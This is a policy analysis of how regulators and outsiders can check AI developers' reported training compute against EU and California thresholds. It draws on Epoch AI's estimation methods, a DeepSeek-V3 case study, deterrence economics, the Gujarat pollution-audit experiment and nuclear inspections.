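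The bill would require independent verification of the reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the limit on research took effect. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the reports. Companies that broke the rules could face daily fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, but the bill does not yet specify the percentage.

Lifland and colleagues also criticise the 10^25 threshold, but unlike Sacks, they worry that it is too high. They think better training methods may soon let companies do much of their AI research with models below it. The bill's restrictions would not cover these models, so Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

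### What regulators may know that the public does not

European officials may already know the training compute of models whose developers do not publish it. Developers notify the Commission when a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP or soon will, and the AI Office can ask them for the total and how they calculated it. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, so they cannot simply publish what they receive. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it can also designate models below the threshold, so a model's presence on the list would not show whether it exceeded the threshold or by how much.

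However, European officials may not know about every large model. The Act regulates developers that place models on the EU market, so a company might not have to report a model that it trained in the United States and used only for its own research there.

The US Commerce Department may still hold information that companies submitted in 2024, but it would describe the plans and models of that time. California's Office of Emergency Services can learn about incidents and internal-model risks that the public never hears about, but not how much compute went into any of the models. Its officials could not use SB 53's routine reports to check whether a developer had wrongly placed a model below 10^26 operations. They would have to ask the developer or start with the same outside estimates as everyone else.

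## Can outsiders estimate the figure well enough to check it?

Outsiders can usually estimate a model's training compute to within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to detect a wildly false figure, but often not accurate enough to tell which side of a threshold the model is on. The most accurate outside estimates also use numbers that the developer published, so outsiders can use them to detect mistakes more reliably than lies.

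### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

According to its *Estimation*, Epoch AI calculates training compute by multiplying a model's parameter and training token counts using the standard formula when the developer has published both. It prefers this to the hardware method, which usually requires a guess about utilisation.

If the developer hasn't published those numbers, Epoch AI looks for the type and number of chips and the length of the run. It fills gaps with news reports or comparisons with similar models, and it assumes that large runs achieve 30 to 50% utilisation. Other missing details can add more uncertainty. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it on a single chip for a week but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. Estimates of the total could differ fourfold depending on those two details.

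Sometimes outsiders have only a developer's remark about cost or about another model to work from. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI inferred from this that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much. This adjustment was reasonable, but it moved the model from below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to right on it.

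Epoch AI can also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median. Because training methods improve, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

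This method tends to overestimate the compute of unusually efficient developers, because their models score as high as models trained with more compute. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the known total was 1.0 × 10^24. Anthropic says outsiders overestimate its compute, and the same bias could contribute to that. In the test, estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but the 90% range extended to a factor of five.

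Epoch AI does not apply the benchmark method to reasoning models, which improve their answers by using more compute after training. It gave no number for OpenAI's o1 and o3, judging only that they probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, given their abilities and the company's resources. The method is therefore least useful for leading models, most of which now reason this way and whose developers disclose less than others do.

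### What the error bands mean near a threshold

Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way. Suppose it estimates a model's compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half of California's threshold and five times the European one. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities are:

| Label | 90% range (FLOP) | Chance the model is above 10^26 | Chance it is below 10^25 |
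|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | 15% | 1% |
| Likely | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 | 31% | 13% |
| Speculative | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 | 37% | 22% |

An estimate labelled "confident" would be good evidence that the model is above the European threshold, but no estimate, whatever its label, would be enough to establish whether the model is above California's threshold of 10^26. To be 95% sure that a model is below 10^26, an outsider would need a confident estimate of 3.3 × 10^25 or less, or a speculative one of 3.2 × 10^24 or less. The limit for speculative estimates is less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, so a speculative estimate could almost never show with that certainty that a leading model is below California's threshold.

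These bands are also wide enough that a developer could report half its actual compute without contradicting an outside estimate. If it used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and reported 6 × 10^25, both figures would be inside even the narrowest band around an estimate of 5 × 10^25.

Some estimates are more accurate than their labels suggest. Epoch AI bases the label on the least certain of three values: compute, parameters and dataset size. Its most precise label covers any estimate within a factor of three. For Llama 3.1 405B, even the simple formula is only about 7% off, if Meta reported its token count correctly. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, and its documentation uses the resulting estimate as an example of a speculative one.

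### Testing DeepSeek-V3's figures against each other

A developer that publishes both its token count and its chip-hours gives outsiders a way to test one against the other. DeepSeek did this in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives:

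6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800. This is a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with export rules. Its peak speed in BF16, a 16-bit format, is 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the chips could have performed:

(2.664 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

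Dividing the first result by the second gives a utilisation of about 35%, which is normal for a large language model.

DeepSeek later published enough detail for a more precise calculation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the training compute as 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. Attention accounts for most of the difference. The higher figure raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and utilisation to 39%, which matches the 38.94% that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek also reported a utilisation of 43.73% for the same training speed, using a convention that counts attention between each token and the tokens after it, which a language model does not use.

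### Is 35% plausible for 8-bit training?

DeepSeek did most of the model's large multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the H800 is twice as fast. Utilisation relative to the 8-bit peak was about 17%, or 19% with the detailed count, both just below the usual range of 20 to 60%. A sceptic might therefore suspect that DeepSeek processed more tokens than it reported.

But the low figure has good technical reasons. DeepSeek kept attention, the output layer and several other components in more precise formats, so the chips could not run at their 8-bit speed throughout. Its mixture-of-experts design also sends tokens back and forth between chips, and the H800's slower connections slow this down. Without special measures, communication would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek overlapped the two, but had to set aside some of each chip's processing units for communication.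 Zhao and colleagues also measured about two seconds of idle time in each 20-second training step.

The reported hours also limit how far the true total could exceed 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At 60% of the 16-bit peak, DeepSeek would have performed 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same hours, it would have needed 105% of the 16-bit peak, or 53% of the 8-bit peak. That rate is theoretically possible but very unlikely, given how much time the chips spent on communication and slower formats. If the hours are correct, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training was almost certainly below the European threshold.

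### What can agreement between the figures prove?

The test can expose an impossible claim. An H800 running at its full 8-bit speed would still need about 460,000 hours to perform 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer that reported 300,000 hours would have made a mistake or lied. The test would also catch a developer that wrote billions instead of trillions or reported the hours for only one stage of training.

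Calculating utilisation from a developer's reported figures can't expose false figures that are consistent with each other. If DeepSeek had halved both its reported token count and its reported GPU hours, the calculated utilisation would still have been 35%. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters because DeepSeek released the model's weights, but they have to trust its figures for tokens and GPU hours. With a closed model, they usually can't confirm the number of parameters either.

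The two numbers may not be separate measurements. DeepSeek stated that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, which comes to exactly 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion tokens. The company may have multiplied a typical training speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours in its logs. Zhao and colleagues give a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, which works out to 2.67 million chip-hours. The close match shows that the two papers report the same training speed, but it does not confirm how long the run lasted.

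DeepSeek's utilisation figure adds little independent evidence because developers normally calculate utilisation from training speed rather than from a counter on the chip, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains.

An outside calculation can also agree with a developer's figure by chance. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and called the agreement with the reported 2.8 million "remarkably good". But he assumed that DeepSeek did most of the training on passages of 32,000 tokens, which greatly increases the compute for attention. DeepSeek used passages that long only after pre-training, in a stage that took about 4% of the total hours. Press also counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, while the usual method counts them as two. Counted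 that way, his total of 2.9 × 10^24 operations would be 5.8 × 10^24, more than one and a half times the total calculated from DeepSeek's own figure for compute per token. His predicted hours were still close to the reported ones because he also assumed chips that worked faster than DeepSeek's did.

Evidence from someone other than the developer would be more convincing. A cloud company's bill or electricity meter readings could confirm how long a training run lasted, but only people with access to these private records can check them.

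### The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for its reported training cost of $5.576 million, which critics considered misleadingly low. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounted for $5.328 million, extending the model to handle longer passages for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek said the total excluded earlier research and experiments.

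The critics wanted to know what it cost to become a company that could train such a model, so they counted the much larger costs of buying the hardware and doing the research that came before the final run. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have cost about $61 million. Renting them for a full year at $2 an hour each would have cost $36 million, and training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a sixth of that time.

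Both sides can be right, because DeepSeek priced the final training run and the critics priced a research programme. DeepSeek's figure is the better guide to the compute used in that run, while the critics' approach gives a more realistic idea of what a competitor would have to spend. Much of the public discussion treated $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model, which DeepSeek had not claimed.

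The dispute also shows why dollars are a poor substitute for FLOP. Press assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour, and got $2.9 million for a similar number of hours. Outsiders who estimate compute from a reported cost have to guess both the hourly price and which expenses the company included.

### Evidence from power and chips

Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute from its electricity supply and chips. OpenAI disclosed that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses these figures to estimate how many chips OpenAI had. It assumes that OpenAI's purchases matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, then divides the capacity by the power each type of chip needs, including its share of the power used by servers and network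 equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts on this basis.

An estimate based on power puts OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second estimate, made as a check from the company's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion that year, gives 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

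The evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity conflicts. An OpenAI memo to its investors put it at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for the Google and Amazon chips it uses alongside Nvidia's. OpenAI may also have had reasons to portray a rival in a particular way to investors. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

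Data centres provide some physical confirmation. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon installed chips equivalent to 470,000 H100s at a campus it built for Anthropic in Indiana. A campus in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, had the equivalent of about 200,000 more.

It is harder to work out who uses the chips at a company like Google, which runs its own AI laboratory, sells advertising and rents chips to others, including Anthropic. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is therefore especially wide, from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, but sales figures like this do not show how the chips were used.

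Outsiders can't identify a training run even from a good estimate of a company's total compute. On Heim and Koessler's assumptions, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 18,000 H100s. The estimated range for the size of OpenAI's fleet spans about 940,000 chips, more than 50 times that number. By Epoch AI's formula for power use, 18,000 H100s would draw about 25 megawatts, little more than 1% of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025. An outsider monitoring the company's electricity use would be unlikely to notice the run.

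### Evidence from company accounts

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish their finances and face legal penalties if they mislead investors, so securities filings are more trustworthy than most of what AI developers publish. In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company submits before listing its shares in the United States. The filing shows that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

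The filing also shows that most of Anthropic's first-half compute cost went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI could separate research compute from other spending for only three companies: Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

But research and development includes experiments, failed runs and data generation as well as final training runs. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, half of what Anthropic spent in the first half of the year would pay for more than 60 runs of that size, but the company could equally have spent all the money on smaller runs. Outsiders therefore cannot use its accounts to check its statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Spending plans are even less informative about past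 runs. Anthropic expects to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), but much of that would pay for capacity it does not yet have.

Total compute is more useful for ruling out large runs at small companies. On Heim and Koessler's assumptions, a developer would need about 4,500 H100s running all year to reach 10^26 FLOP. A developer that clearly had fewer and did not rent others could not have completed such a run in a year. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have performed about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at the speed they achieved for DeepSeek-V3. That is well below California's threshold but above the European one, so even for this fairly small cluster, an outsider would need to know how DeepSeek divided the year between runs to tell whether any single run crossed the European threshold.

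## When would a developer report truthfully?

A developer has a financial reason to report truthfully if the penalty it expects for lying is larger than the gain. Regulators have little experience with false compute reports, so most of the evidence on how companies behave comes from other fields, mainly pollution control and nuclear inspections.

### Four ways a report can mislead

A compute report can mislead because the developer made an honest mistake, chose a favourable but permitted way of counting, left something out or lied.

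A developer can easily misreport compute by accident. Erben and colleagues note that the hardware and architecture methods can give estimates for the same model that differ by up to a factor of two. Even the European Commission, in its guidelines, confused a model's width with its number of parameters. The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers for negligent errors as well as deliberate ones, which gives them a reason to check their calculations.

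A developer can also follow the rules and still give a misleadingly low figure. The Commission's exemption for teacher models lets a company leave out much of the compute behind a distilled model. Some developers have openly published narrow totals. DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure excluded earlier research, and Thomson Reuters' FLOP total excluded the training of the Qwen model it built on. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, warns that thresholds may encourage companies to game the count instead of reducing risks. Cohere has an interest in lighter rules, but the open questions about counting make its warning plausible.

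Developers are known to withhold some compute figures. OpenAI and Meta stopped publishing their totals, and Anthropic gave only an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. A regulator with the power to demand these figures can obtain them, but only for models it knows about.

Outright false reporting is mainly a hypothetical concern. Erben and colleagues worry that developers could understate a model's compute to escape stricter rules, or fail to declare a large training run, but their chapter on verification gives no example of either. Still, a lack of exposed cases would be weak evidence of honesty when so few people check. Heyes pointed out in *Making Things Stick* (1998), a survey of research on environmental enforcement, that official compliance rates are likely to rise when inspectors do less, because they find fewer violations.

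### When does lying pay?

Economists usually treat breaking a rule as a gamble. In the simplest version, which Heyes sets out, a company obeys a rule if obeying costs no more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. The same reasoning applies to a false compute report. If G is what the developer gains by lying, p the chance that it has to pay a penalty and F the size of that penalty, lying does not pay when:

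p × F > G, or p > G / F

The gain includes what the developer saves by avoiding the duties and any profit from releasing its model sooner. The table shows how high p must be for several illustrative gains, using the maximum penalties in California (in dollars) and the EU (in euros).

| Gain from lying | California ($1 million) | EU, small developer (€15 million) | EU, turnover of €20 billion (€600 million) |
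|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 50% | 3.3% | 0.08% |
| 5 million | Cannot deter | 33% | 0.8% |
| 50 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 8.3% |
| 300 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 50% |

California's penalty cannot deter a single violation worth more than $1 million to the developer, even if the state is certain to discover it. But California also requires less than the EU, so a developer that already publishes safety reports on its smaller models would save very little by falsely reporting that a model used less than 10^26 FLOP. The EU's stricter duties make lying more tempting, but its fines for large companies are hundreds of times higher.

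A developer that lies is less likely to be fined than to be inspected. If a regulator examines 20% of reports, detects half of the false reports it examines, and fines the developer in half of those cases, a false report has a 5% chance of leading to a fine. The expected fine would then be $50,000 in California and, if the Commission imposed the maximum, €30 million for the large company in the EU. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the EU figure would fall to €3 million.

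### Making honesty cheaper

A regulator can also encourage truthful reports by reducing what an honest company has to pay. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell analysed a system in which people who break a rule can confess and pay a fixed sanction, r. Those who don't confess risk an examination, with probability p, and a larger sanction, s. If they care only about the expected cost, they confess when:

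r ≤ p × s

If the regulator sets r equal to p × s, a violator expects to pay the same amount whether or not it confesses. The rule therefore deters violations just as well as one without confessions, but the regulator no longer has to examine those who confess. Suppose it oversees 100 companies, 30 of which break the rule, and it examines 20% of those that do not confess. If all 30 violators confess, it needs 14 examinations instead of 20. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) reports that Malik (1993) also showed that self-reporting can achieve a given level of compliance at a lower cost.

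Exceeding a compute threshold is not an offence, so for AI developers r is the cost of the extra duties it triggers. The model suggests that regulators should concentrate on developers that report totals below the threshold or report nothing, because a developer that admits to exceeding it has already accepted those duties. The AI Act's record-keeping exemption for open-source models below the threshold is therefore risky, because it applies to developers that regulators should be checking.

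Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning also applies to a developer that discovers an honest mistake in an old report. If staying silent carries a 1% chance of a €600 million fine, the expected penalty is €6 million. The developer has a financial reason to correct the figure only if doing so would cost less than that, including any fine and the duties that the correct figure would trigger. A regulator that wants corrections therefore has to treat self-reported errors much more leniently than errors it discovers itself.

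Harsher rules can make reports less truthful. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, found that when companies report their own pollution, lower fines for breaking the limit can lead more of them to comply. Heyes explains that high pollution penalties can discourage companies from reporting honestly. Similarly, suppose the expected penalty for a false compute report is €30 million. A developer would gain nothing by lying to avoid duties that cost €20 million, but would profit from lying if lawmakers raised that cost to €40 million without improving enforcement.

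Small lies near a threshold are the hardest to deter. A developer whose model used 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid the European presumption of systemic risk by hiding just under 2% of its compute. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulates a similar problem in which companies declare how people use their AI systems, and a regulator decides whether to certify them. The companies can exaggerate the share of safer uses. Without a penalty, 2.4% of declarations were truthful, and in about 46% of cases the regulator gave an approval that the true uses did not support.

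The simulation then added a penalty that increased with the size of the distortion. With a moderately high penalty, unsupported approvals fell to 0.2%, almost the same rate as with completely truthful declarations. Some companies still lied, because a slight exaggeration was enough to cross the certification threshold. The median penalty needed to stop a lie was 1.33 on the simulation's scale, but the maximum was 939.

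A regulator may not need to stop every such lie. A model 2% above the compute threshold is hardly more dangerous than one 2% below it, so missing a small understatement does little harm, but large understatements matter more. Heyes notes that once a company has decided to break a rule, the size of its violation depends on how quickly the penalty rises with that size. If the fine were the same for hiding 2% of a model's compute as for hiding 80%, a developer that had decided to hide 2% would have no reason to stop there.

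The regulator also has to keep checking after companies start to tell the truth. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) explains why this is difficult. If a regulator expects every report to be true, it has no immediate reason to pay for an audit, but companies that notice this can then lie safely. The paper proposes that the regulator commit in advance to an audit rate, whatever companies report, and make sure it can collect the fines. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to check compute figures but does not set a minimum rate of checks.

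### Reputation, investors and employees

The simple model leaves out damage to a developer's reputation, which may cost far more than any fine. If the discovery of a false report reduced the value of a $500 billion company by 0.1%, its owners would lose $500 million. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $25 million, or 500 times the expected fine in California. The loss could be much smaller if customers saw the false report as a technical dispute about counting. Concern for reputation can also lead developers to report false figures. A start-up might overstate its compute to look like a serious competitor, or understate it to look efficient.

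US securities law gives companies that sell shares to the public another reason to report truthfully. Investors can sue over false statements in the documents a company files before listing its shares, if the statements were important enough to affect an investment decision. A FLOP total might not meet that test, and a confidential report to the Commission is not a statement to investors. But a company that knowingly gave a regulator a false figure would have a hidden legal risk that investors might want to know about. Securities law therefore adds the most pressure when the lie could lead to a very large fine or the loss of a market.

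Employees can make a false report much more likely to be discovered. If 50 people know that a report is false, and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. But few employees may know enough to recognise a false report, because one team may run the training, another may generate synthetic data, and a lawyer may prepare the report. To hide an entire training run, a company would need everyone who worked on it to stay silent, whereas a few people could lower the reported total by changing one assumption about utilisation.

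Erben and colleagues discuss letting employees of both developers and cloud companies report violations anonymously. The AI Act already extends the EU's rules against retaliation to people who report breaches of the Act. California's SB 53 specifically protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents. That may not include an engineer who only runs the training cluster, though other state laws may protect that person. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, but this would help only if the false compute figure broke securities law.

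### False readings in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence of false reporting. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, but the regulator rarely checked their work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000. This suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

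*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a treatment group and left the others under the old rules. They chose the treatment group's auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also received higher pay.

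To measure false reporting under the old rules, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings at some of the other factories too. The results for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, were striking:

| Factories under the old rules | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Auditors invented many readings just below the limit, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. They also reported such readings for some very clean factories, probably because making up a figure cost less than measuring. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

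The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

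Duflo and colleagues changed the choice of auditor, the pay and the checks together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Higher pay alone, for instance, would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor. The experiment also concerned false reports by auditors, not by factories, so it is better evidence on how to organise compute audits than on how often developers lie. If AI developers choose and pay the auditors of their compute figures, those auditors will have the same conflict of interest.

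A cluster of compute figures just below a threshold would be harder to interpret than a similar cluster of pollution readings. A factory cannot easily keep its true readings within a narrow range because pollution varies from day to day, but an honest developer can plan a training run to end just below the threshold.

### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything stated is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked the nuclear material that countries had declared. It regularly inspected such material at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

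The IAEA concluded that it had to look for undeclared activities as well. In 1997, it adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors more information, access to more places and wider use of environmental samples. An AI regulator could repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq by checking a developer's declared training runs but not what the other chips in the same data centre were doing.

Better checks on declared runs would do little to expose undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance on the route where detection is least likely, because a rational violator will choose that route. If inspectors would discover 90% of understated totals but only 5% of undeclared runs, a developer that wanted to cheat would hide the run, and raising the 90% to 99% would hardly help. This assumes that hiding a run is practical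 and that the developer does not spread small violations across several routes.

Nuclear inspectors also have physical evidence that a country cannot easily alter. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA analysed samples from the site and found signs that it had separated plutonium several times. A completed training run leaves mainly digital records, most of which the developer controls.

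### Where the comparisons fail

The economic models usually assume many small companies, but only a few developers train the largest AI models. Rablen and Samuel show that when there are few companies, whether self-reporting increases compliance depends on how strongly they compete and whether larger companies cost more to inspect. A regulator also has less to check when there are few developers. The abandoned US reporting rules would have affected at most 15 companies. If each trained two very large models a year, there would be 30 models, and a regulator could reasonably examine all of them rather than a 20% sample of six.

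Large training runs are also too expensive to repeat. In Gujarat, engineers could return to the same chimney within days and take another reading. At Heim and Koessler's prices, repeating a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, so a checker normally has to rely on evidence from the original run. Erben and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could split that run among several cloud companies so that none of them would see the total.

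Finally, pollution inspectors had an agreed measure. The legal limit for particulate matter was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and the colleges measured particulates using the same procedures. By contrast, two honest experts could disagree several-fold about a model's training compute because they counted different work. A regulator that accused a developer of lying would have to prove that the reported figure was false under the applicable rule, not just lower than the regulator's own estimate. Heyes notes that the risk of punishing innocent companies is one of the strongest arguments against very high penalties.

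A vague rule for counting training compute weakens deterrence even if the regulator finds every discrepancy. If a court accepted half of all deliberate understatements as reasonable interpretations of the rule, the chance of a penalty would fall by half. A clearer rule could restore deterrence without more inspections.

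## What could verify a reported figure from inside?

A fine deters false reports only if the regulator can detect them, and estimates from public evidence are rarely accurate enough for that. The developer's files, cloud companies' records and the chips themselves contain better evidence. Erben and colleagues distinguish checks that test a declared figure from checks that find undeclared runs, and note that a few can do both. The table applies their distinction to the main options, including some newer than their study.

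| Check | What the checker needs | Tests a declared figure? | Finds undeclared runs? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained records | Documents from the developer | Yes | No | Required in the EU |
| Workload logs | The developer's database and an auditor | Yes | Only on logged chips | Proposed |
| Cloud-provider confirmation | Billing and usage data | Yes | Not by itself | Data exists, but sharing is voluntary |
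| Customer identification and maps of clusters | Records from cloud companies and chip sellers | No | Yes | Proposed |
| Whistleblower channels | A willing employee | Yes | Yes | In force in the EU and California |
| Power measurement | Sensors in the data centre | Yes | Yes | Small experiments |
| Counters and snapshots on chips | New firmware or hardware | Yes | Yes | Proposed |

### Records that developers keep

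The easiest check uses the records of training compute, training time and energy use that the AI Act already requires. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for two compute totals, one calculated from the hardware and one from the model's design, and treating a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Smaller differences are weak evidence, because honest calculations can differ by a factor of two. The comparison also cannot detect a developer that falsifies both totals consistently.

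A third calculation estimates compute from the energy figure. At 40% utilisation and the 1,450 watts that Epoch AI assumes for each H100, one kilowatt-hour is enough for about 10^18 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 10 million kilowatt-hours. A developer that reported this much energy but only 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have to explain why its run was half as efficient as these assumptions imply. The electricity supplier has its own meter readings, which the developer can't edit. But a meter for a whole data centre helps only if the regulator can separate the training run's electricity use from that of everything else in the building.

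A developer's plans for a training run can also help verify the compute it reports. According to Erben and colleagues, developers settle the details of a large run between a few days and two weeks before it starts. By then they know which clusters they will use, what utilisation to expect and how long the run could take. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers include this information when they notify the Commission. A developer that wanted to understate its total would then have to falsify the plan as well, or explain later why the run was so much smaller than planned.

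### Workload logs open to an auditor

An auditor with access to a company's logs could check its computing work job by job. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose such a system in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to slow AI development by devoting less of their compute to making models more capable, and rivals would trust a promise to do this only if someone checked the records.

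The company would first log every workload in a single database, recording the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or customer responsible. Entries for research jobs would include the code and datasets, with links to any other jobs or AI agents they started. Entries for customer use would include the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results were later used in training.

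Next, the company would convert hours on different chips to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and staff would classify each workload by whether it helps make models more capable. Research that improves both capability and safety would count as capability research. The company would also estimate its idle compute, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

The company would then publish how it had divided its compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the result. In an example from the proposal, capability research takes 64% of compute, serving customers 19%, idle chips 7%, safeguards against misuse 4% and other research 4%. The remaining 2% serves customers but also produces training data. Each report would describe the method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error rate.

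These percentages would not reveal the training compute of any model. An auditor could calculate it from the log by finding every job that contributed to the model, adding up the chip-hours and applying the hardware formula. The links between jobs would help the auditor find work outside the main run, such as generating synthetic data. The proposed log has no field for utilisation, so the auditor would still have to get that from another source.

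*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's work into two tasks: confirming that the company used its visible compute as it claims, and confirming that it has no hidden compute. Sampling helps with the first task. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of about 30 projects, chosen at random in proportion to compute, from those they class as unrelated to capability. If a company had mislabelled 10% of the compute in that class, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled only 1%, the chance would be 26%. Readers would also have to recognise from the company's own description that the project was mislabelled.

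Sampling the log does not help an auditor find hidden compute, because a company would not log it. The auditor would need other evidence, such as purchase records and cloud bills.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, during which companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. This estimate assumes stronger auditing than the basic system includes, and companies under significant pressure to evade it. They support the estimate with argument but have not tested it in a trial. In the version on their organisation's blog, they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

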